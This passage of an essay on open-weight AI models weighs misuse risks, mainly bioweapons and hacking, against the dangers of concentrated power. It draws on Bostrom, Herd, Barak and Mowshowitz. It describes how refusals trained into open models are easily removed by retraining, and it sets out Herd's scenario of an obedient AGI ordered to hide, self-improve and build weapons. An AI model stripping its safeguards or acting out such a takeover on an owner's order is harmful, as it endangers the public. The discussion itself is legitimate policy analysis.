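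The last good opportunity to stop a biological attack comes before the attacker has a working weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Laboratories can vet their staff and control access to hazardous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to try to get past these controls, so that governments find the gaps before attackers do.

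Screening DNA orders is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which AI model, if any, the customer used. But every supplier has to take part, because a customer refused by one can go to another that doesn't check, just as a user can switch to a hosting service without filters. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, foresaw a related problem if anyone could buy a machine for making DNA, and suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. As Bengio and colleagues noted, there is little evidence on how well order screening works against attackers who use AI.

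Laboratory skill is the other main barrier. A model that could reliably tell a novice what had gone wrong would weaken it. The models in OpenAI's gpt-oss study were still poor at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which is reassuring about that generation. But Toner already thought in 2025 that companies could clearly foresee models able to help novices make known pathogens, and that preparations should start at once.

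Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of an open model. We can infer less from this than we could from a similar absence of fraud, because attempted biological attacks are rare and capable models are new. Some people do have the motive. Bostrom notes that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, sought biological weapons.

Once an infectious agent is spreading, the remaining defences are early detection, protective equipment, treatments and vaccines. Toner lists them as ways to use the time before a capability spreads, while stressing that she is not a biosecurity expert. These defences would also help against natural epidemics, so a government can justify paying for them even if it doubts that AI will help terrorists. But they take a long time to build, and she accepts that the available time may be too short. They also protect countries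 unequally. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable each country is to AI-related risks and how well it can cope and adapt. These indicators would help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, since the weights will reach the least prepared countries as well as the best prepared.

Because so much depends on defences that don't yet exist, the case for also acting on the model is stronger here. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* supports building resilience but says resilience should not excuse risks that someone could have prevented earlier. It recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that give attackers an advantage. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data before publication would fit that advice, and most users would lose little.

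### When one success is too many

Suppose ten people each try once to misuse a model, and a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, the same as the chance that at least one of ten developers publishes if each has a 10% chance of doing so. If the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. The table gives this chance for larger numbers of people and better defences.

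| People who try | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 63% |

For fraud, a 65% chance of at least one success is tolerable, because the harm depends on the total loss, which falls in proportion to the share of attempts that succeed. If each of the ten would otherwise have stolen $2,000, a defence that stops 90% of attempts reduces the expected loss from $20,000 to $2,000. Somebody will probably still lose money, but a bank can refund them.

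Because a pandemic virus spreads on its own, the first successful release may do nearly all the damage. If ten people make a serious attempt, a defence that stops each of them 90% of the time, which would be excellent against fraud, leaves a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Stopping each person 99% of the time still leaves a 10% chance, and getting it down to 1% requires stopping each person 99.9% of the time. If open weights raise the number of people who can make a serious attempt from ten to 100, that 99.9% defence leaves a chance of about 10%.

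Several imperfect defences can work well together. If DNA screening and laboratory controls each stop 90% of attempts independently, together they stop 99%, and a third such layer would raise that to 99.9%. In practice the layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because someone skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Attempts may not be independent of each other either. If one attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen and tells nine others, all ten can exploit the same weakness. But police who catch one attacker may also learn enough to stop others.

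The calculation also shows that a technology can be dangerous even if most people use it to protect themselves. After replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe argued in his newsletter *Jural Networks* that widespread access to technologies that favour defence can still increase risk. A biology model might help a thousand vaccine researchers for every person who wants to cause an epidemic, and still do more harm than good if that one person succeeds.

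Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this point. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

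He calls the present way of governing the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The first danger he considers, and the one closest to misuse of open weights, is a technology so destructive and easy to use that these few people could succeed.

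In two of his imaginary cases, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a weapon. In the first, they make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive in a world where this was possible. In the second, they make a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Both cases require the same skill and time, so a test that measured only how much a model helped the attackers would give the same result for each.

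Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If the hypothesis is true of a capability that open weights could supply, the governance assumption fails for that capability, because the default condition he describes includes police and courts that act mostly after a crime.

His general remedies are drastic. They include effective global government and policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out such an attack. Such policing would require constant surveillance everywhere. Toner wants to avoid these controls, and many people would find them hard to accept even to prevent a pandemic. Bostrom also allows for narrower protections, such as monitoring DNA suppliers and requiring background checks in some laboratories. In his account, a period of vulnerability ends when defenders can prevent unacceptable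 damage at a reasonable cost, so better vaccines and faster detection could make it safe to publish a biological capability that would be far too dangerous to publish now.

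## How defenders of narrow alignment reply

Seth Herd, who expects developers to aim for AI that follows instructions, fears that such AI could become the kind of technology Bostrom describes, which a few people could use to end civilisation. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) supposes that the technical work succeeds and asks what people would then do with the result. Alignment researchers will find this harder to answer than the example of the fraudster, because disaster follows even when they achieve everything they are working for.

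### Herd's argument about proliferation

Herd argues that the first AGIs will probably be built to follow instructions, because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. They can also give a respectable reason for this choice, since a system that follows instructions is probably easier to build and correct than one that pursues the good of humanity.

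The owners of the first AGI could use it to stop anyone else from building one, which alignment researchers call a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, this would mean breaking into rivals' computers to sabotage their work and then watching the whole world for new projects. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and Herd at first thought the owners probably wouldn't try. If they don't, more and more people acquire an AGI, and before long the AGIs can improve themselves without human help.

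Herd compares the owners' position to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They would all be safer if everyone held back, but any of them can order an AGI to hide, build factories somewhere remote, make itself more intelligent and develop weapons until it can win. Whoever gives that order first probably wins. Herd expects the first to do so to be one of the worst owners, because decent people hesitate to risk mass death. The AGI does what its owner wants throughout this scenario.

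The argument doesn't depend on open weights, since spies could steal an AGI and rival companies could build their own. But publishing the weights would be the quickest way to increase the number of owners. Today's open models are far from what Herd describes, and most people who download a large one can't afford to improve it much. Alexander finds this less frightening than what he expected in 2016, when he assumed anyone with an open model could be their own frontier lab. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2 suggests that a well-funded group can still improve an open model substantially.

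### Objections from Herd's readers

Herd asked readers to convince him he was wrong, and many tried. One pointed out a tension between two steps in his argument. If the first attack wins, then a well-meaning owner who acts first should also win, so a pivotal act can't be as hard as he says. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, and that the worst owner might carry it out. He later changed his mind about this step and now thinks the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk.

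Another reader saw no reason why rapid growth should favour attackers. Defenders would also have AGIs and would start with far more resources, so the balance might not change. Herd replied that decent owners would start growing later because they would be reluctant to turn the Moon into a weapons factory, and that releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something to withstand it. But he accepted that nobody knows what the balance would be.

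A third objection was that peaceful owners would outnumber aggressive ones and could unite against an attacker, so each new owner would make an attack less attractive. Nuclear deterrence works partly this way. Herd thinks the comparison fails because a country that starts a nuclear war expects to be destroyed, while someone with a superhuman inventor might expect to survive comfortably without any allies.

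The objection about growth is the most damaging, because Herd's conclusion depends on attack being easier than defence. If it isn't, a world with many owners could be fairly stable. The evidence is thin. One participant in the discussion was astonished to know of no literature on the question, and was relying on an old forum post and a 30-vote Twitter poll that favoured attack.

### Mowshowitz on models people can already download

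Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #179 Part 2*, makes a blunter argument about models that exist or soon will. Under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", he argues that anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its restrictions. He doesn't think every open model is dangerous. He accepts that people can disagree about how capable a model has to be before this matters, and says the level has turned out higher than he expected.

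At the end of July he thought open models would probably match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview within a year. Society could then repair enough software in time, put up with the damage, or find a way to make the models safe. He thinks the last is impossible and expects a mix of the first two, followed by the same problem with the next generation of models. About a month later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview.

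Casper disagrees that nothing can be done. He argued in his November 2025 talk that developers have methods that could meaningfully reduce the risks of open models. The two claims are partly compatible, since a safeguard can reduce a risk without removing it. The evidence about filtering suggests that Mowshowitz is right about hacking, which nobody has managed to separate from ordinary programming. If he also means virology, he goes too far, because filtering there would at least stop many people who lack money or expertise.

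### Alignment is needed in any case

A defender of narrow alignment could accept both arguments and still keep working on it. An AI that ignores its operator is dangerous whoever the operator is, and a hospital or police force can't protect anyone with a system it can't direct. On this view, researchers have to solve alignment whether or not governments can handle misuse, just as engineers have to make brakes work whether or not the police can catch dangerous drivers.

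Some people who worry about open weights hold parts of this view. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) worries most about AI takeover, which could kill most or all of humanity. He thinks open models can reduce that danger, other things being equal, because they speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI. Herd argues that companies will try to build obedient AI with or without help from alignment researchers, so it is better to help those attempts succeed.

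This is a complete defence of the definition of intent alignment. Defending the research requires a further argument, because better obedience could reduce one danger and increase another. Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control from 10% to 4%. If it also raises the chance of a catastrophe through misuse from 2% to 5%, the total falls from about 12% to 9%, and the research is worth doing. If governance is so weak that the chance of catastrophic misuse rises to 12% instead, the research increases the total to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reply still depends on governance working to some extent.

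Alignment research could also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not a system goes rogue. He therefore thinks that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophe.

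Barak supports part of this by assuming that developers can't build superhuman AI until they learn to train models on tasks too hard for people to supervise. He counts following instructions on such tasks as part of the same challenge. If developers never learn, he says, AI's abilities and risks will both be much more limited. A reader of *Machines of Faithful Obedience* objected that models might become superhuman by applying what they learned on easier tasks, or by learning from flawed feedback, even if no one can ensure that they obey.

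The case for alignment research is strong if the reader is right that powerful AI will arrive whether or not researchers solve alignment. But if Barak is right, solving alignment is part of what makes misuse so dangerous, and researchers can't leave misuse to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think preventing catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI will require other technical work, such as methods for controlling AI systems, and especially good governance, which they call essential. In 2024, Herd was unsure whether to keep working on alignment before thinking through what would happen if it succeeded.

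### Computing power in responsible hands

Barak defends the governance assumption more directly. He accepts that some people will have AIs that are disobedient or that obey bad instructions. He thinks the world can handle this if the vast majority of the computing power used to run AI goes to systems that are faithful and obedient to responsible actors, and if people work to shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence.

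The first condition suits open weights quite well, because it limits how much criminals can do with a model without requiring anyone to keep the model from them. Downloading a model is cheap, but running it on a large scale is expensive. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A criminal group might rent a server that can run a few copies, while a large company could run thousands to look for flaws in its own software.

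The second condition depends partly on timing. Barak expects people to develop both offensive and defensive uses of AI eventually, and thinks the order makes a huge difference. For any new application, he suggests asking whether the world would be more stable if everyone had it, including adversaries. This question applies directly to open-weight models, because almost anyone can obtain their capabilities once the weights are released.

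A reader who otherwise disagreed with much of the essay accepted that defenders could probably cope if good actors controlled most of the AI and took careful, possibly drastic, measures, but he doubted that good actors would take them.

### Where computing power helps

Computing power matters a great deal in hacking, since a defender with more of it can search more code and find more flaws. Barak points to the iPhone as an encouraging example, because each generation has been harder to break into than the last and even governments now struggle to do it. But the makers of the clinic's booking software have neither Apple's money nor its ability to send a fix to every device.

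How much computing power responsible actors own also matters less than how much of it they use for defence. Suppose criminals have 1% of the world's AI computing power and use all of it to attack software, while responsible actors have the other 99% but use only a thousandth of it for security. The criminals are then using about ten times as much computing power as the defenders. Defenders gain more from each flaw they find, because one repair can protect everyone who uses the program, but only after somebody has written and installed it. More computing power would not have given more time to the maintainers who struggled to keep up with the Mythos Preview scan.

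Barak himself notes that much depends on how defenders' effort relates to attackers' effort. In cryptography, adding one bit to a secret key roughly doubles the work of trying every possible key, while adding almost no work for the defender. He calls this extremely lucky. He is discussing how reliable alignment could become, but the point applies to misuse as well. Defenders probably have no such advantage in searching for software flaws, because they and attackers run similar models on the same code.

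Biology is a worse case for Barak's first condition. Someone who wants to make a virus needs the right advice from one copy of a capable model, which would take a tiny share of the world's computing power. Defenders with nearly all the rest could design a vaccine within days, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate people. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave biology as his example of a strong advantage for attackers. He worries that models may be able to help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

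Amodei was responding to the industry's open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability, and that open models broaden defence. Their argument is mainly about cybersecurity, where it is reasonable. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, and wants each model tested before release to settle the question. Open access to a biology model would help vaccine designers, but they need factories and trial volunteers more than they need models.

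For viruses, nearly everything depends on Barak's second condition. He mentions building up vaccine development before anyone uses AI to enable attacks, but governments have so far been slow to prepare such downstream defences.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander is calmer about biology, for reasons that don't depend on computing power. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first successful attack with AI might kill two people instead of one. Governments would then panic and ban open models long before anyone could wipe out a town.

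This prediction and Greenblatt's could both be right, though they look very different. Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody published such models. If there were a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 a year, but nobody would die in 99 years out of 100, so a historical median can't show whether such a risk exists.

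Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. His plan also depends on each open model being only a little more dangerous than the last. If biological ability jumped as hacking ability did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the first model that alarmed governments might already be too dangerous, and a ban would leave every downloaded copy working.

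### Models with good values of their own

Some critics of narrow alignment would rather build AI that cares about doing right and would refuse to help a criminal, even one who owned it. A reader of Herd's post argued that researchers should prioritize AIs that do the right thing, since an AI that can follow any instruction should be able to follow that one. Herd agreed with the aim but asked whom it would be right for. He also couldn't think of a technical method for making an AI good that wouldn't work equally well for making it obedient to one person.

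Open weights pose a simpler problem, because anyone who has them can retrain a model with good values to obey. Another of Herd's readers said the good values of current open models were easy to remove without much loss of ability, and Herd agreed that this kind of training is far too weak to last. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes the same criticism of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training Claude on a written set of principles. The method may protect a hosted model, but it would offer little or no defence if the weights were public.

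Most of the direct evidence concerns trained refusals, which are a fairly shallow part of a model's behaviour. Values that influenced everything a model did might be harder to remove. However, a criminal only has to retrain the model until it helps with one sort of crime, which doesn't require turning a kind model into a cruel one. Filtering the training data also doesn't help much with general tendencies like these values.

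One reader of Herd's post hoped that engineers could lock a conscience into the hardware, perhaps with chips that destroy themselves if anyone tampers with them. Another replied that someone with full control of a machine can replace its chips, so robust safeguards would require keeping both the hardware and the software away from bad actors. A conscience that nobody could remove would also have a serious disadvantage, because the developer couldn't correct the model's values if they were slightly wrong or if circumstances changed. Obedience appeals to Herd partly because it allows such corrections.

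A model's good values mainly restrain people who use it without holding its weights, such as a customer of a hosted service who wants help with a crime. They could not reliably stop anyone who can retrain the model, which for an open model means anyone with enough skill or with access to a derivative.

The retraining argument does move most of the blame from obedience to release, because open weights would cause the same problem even if researchers had aimed at good values from the start. But it doesn't justify the assumption that governance will handle misuse. Researchers who work on obedience need somebody else to control misuse, and the argument shows that researchers who work on good values do too once the weights are public.

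### The danger of keeping weights private

Keeping the most capable models private would avoid any risks that come from publishing their weights. But a few companies and governments would then have obedient AI that nobody else could match, and they could misuse it too.

Because Barak expects alignment to succeed, he worries that a government could have an endless supply of highly intelligent agents that never disobey. He recalls people who did disobey, such as Edward Snowden, who exposed American surveillance programmes; Mark Felt, the Watergate source; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Governments are unlikely to deploy an AI that would leak their secrets or refuse to launch a nuclear weapon. He suggests keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions, making government AI put the constitution and other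 laws ahead of its instructions, and opening its records to freedom of information requests.

These measures would help most against officials who act within a working legal system. A leader whom the courts could no longer restrain could presumably change the AI's instructions or have it retrained. The law would have to restrain the holder of the weights, as it has to restrain a criminal with an open model, but the leader may also control the police.

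Barak also thinks a single dominant company would be tempted to keep its best models for its own research, where problems could develop that only outside use would reveal. Two companies with similar models have a reason to release them, because whichever does so gains customers. He uses "release" to mean letting other people use a model, which a company can also do through a hosted service, so his argument is a good one for competition but doesn't show that anyone should publish weights.

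The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published go further and argue that a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose systems may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but oppose a ban. Mowshowitz thinks commercial interest explains most of their support for open weights, since companies that sell chips or cloud services benefit when somebody else's models are cheap. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't answer their argument.

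The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models in June 2026 is some evidence for the signatories' view. Dependence on a hosted model is a weakness for a newspaper that the government dislikes, or for a foreign hospital. Alexander thinks people could stay independent of AI companies without open weights, but that the ways to do it would be fewer and harder.

Open weights are a weaker check on a government's own use of AI. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will develop the most powerful models and use them for repression or permanent military superiority. He notes in the Anthropic statement that such a state could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army and the security services. Publishing other models would not prevent this. Citizens could use the published models to protect their communications or analyse public records,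 but the state would have far more computing power.

Two defences of open release conflict. One is that responsible actors will have more computing power than criminals and can therefore contain those who have open models. The other is that open models help citizens resist an oppressive government, but a government with more computing power could contain them in the same way. Someone can consistently hold both views only by arguing that citizens need less power to protect their freedom than criminals need to do serious harm. That may be true of private communication and independent research, but it would be hard to defend for an AGI that could develop weapons.

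Mowshowitz argues that open release could lead to more concentrated power. If people can freely download models capable of causing a catastrophe, governments will eventually have to watch what everyone does with them, which could lead to an authoritarian state. He thinks people would stay much freer if developers never published such models. For researchers who need to study a model's internal workings, he prefers giving them access to the weights without publishing them, though this carries some risk of a leak.

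### How few owners would be safe

Herd used to dismiss the fear of concentrated power, partly because he assumed humans wouldn't control advanced AI for long. An interview with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin helped change his mind. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Herd (2024) accepts that an obedient AGI could keep a dictator in power indefinitely, and that the people who fight hardest for power tend to get it. He still considers distributing AGI widely more dangerous. In a comment on Barak's essay, he asks how many people could control a mind able to invent world-destroying technologies before one of them used it.

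A calculation shows why Herd wants few owners. Suppose each owner of an AGI independently has a 0.1% chance of launching a catastrophic attack in any year. With nine owners, as many as there are countries with nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.9% a year. With 1,000 owners, it is 63% a year. Over 50 years, even nine owners would have a 36% chance of at least one attack, which fits Herd's view that humanity could survive a handful of government-controlled AGIs for a while but not indefinitely.

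The calculation assumes that defenders can't stop an attack, which was the weak point of his original argument. It also leaves out what the nine owners might do to everyone else without attacking each other. Restricting AGI to fewer owners lowers the first risk and probably raises the second, so the number of owners alone can't settle the matter.

Herd therefore cares a good deal about who the owners are. He thinks the plan least likely to fail is to put an obedient AGI under a reasonably trustworthy authority, such as a democratic government or an international consortium, only until people have worked out, with the AGI's help, how to build one with good values. He would like the consortium to choose its leaders for their knowledge and incorruptible character, although he calls the idea extremely vague and can imagine many ways for politics to distort it. He also concedes that even a democracy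 with sole control of such a system would only have to fail once.
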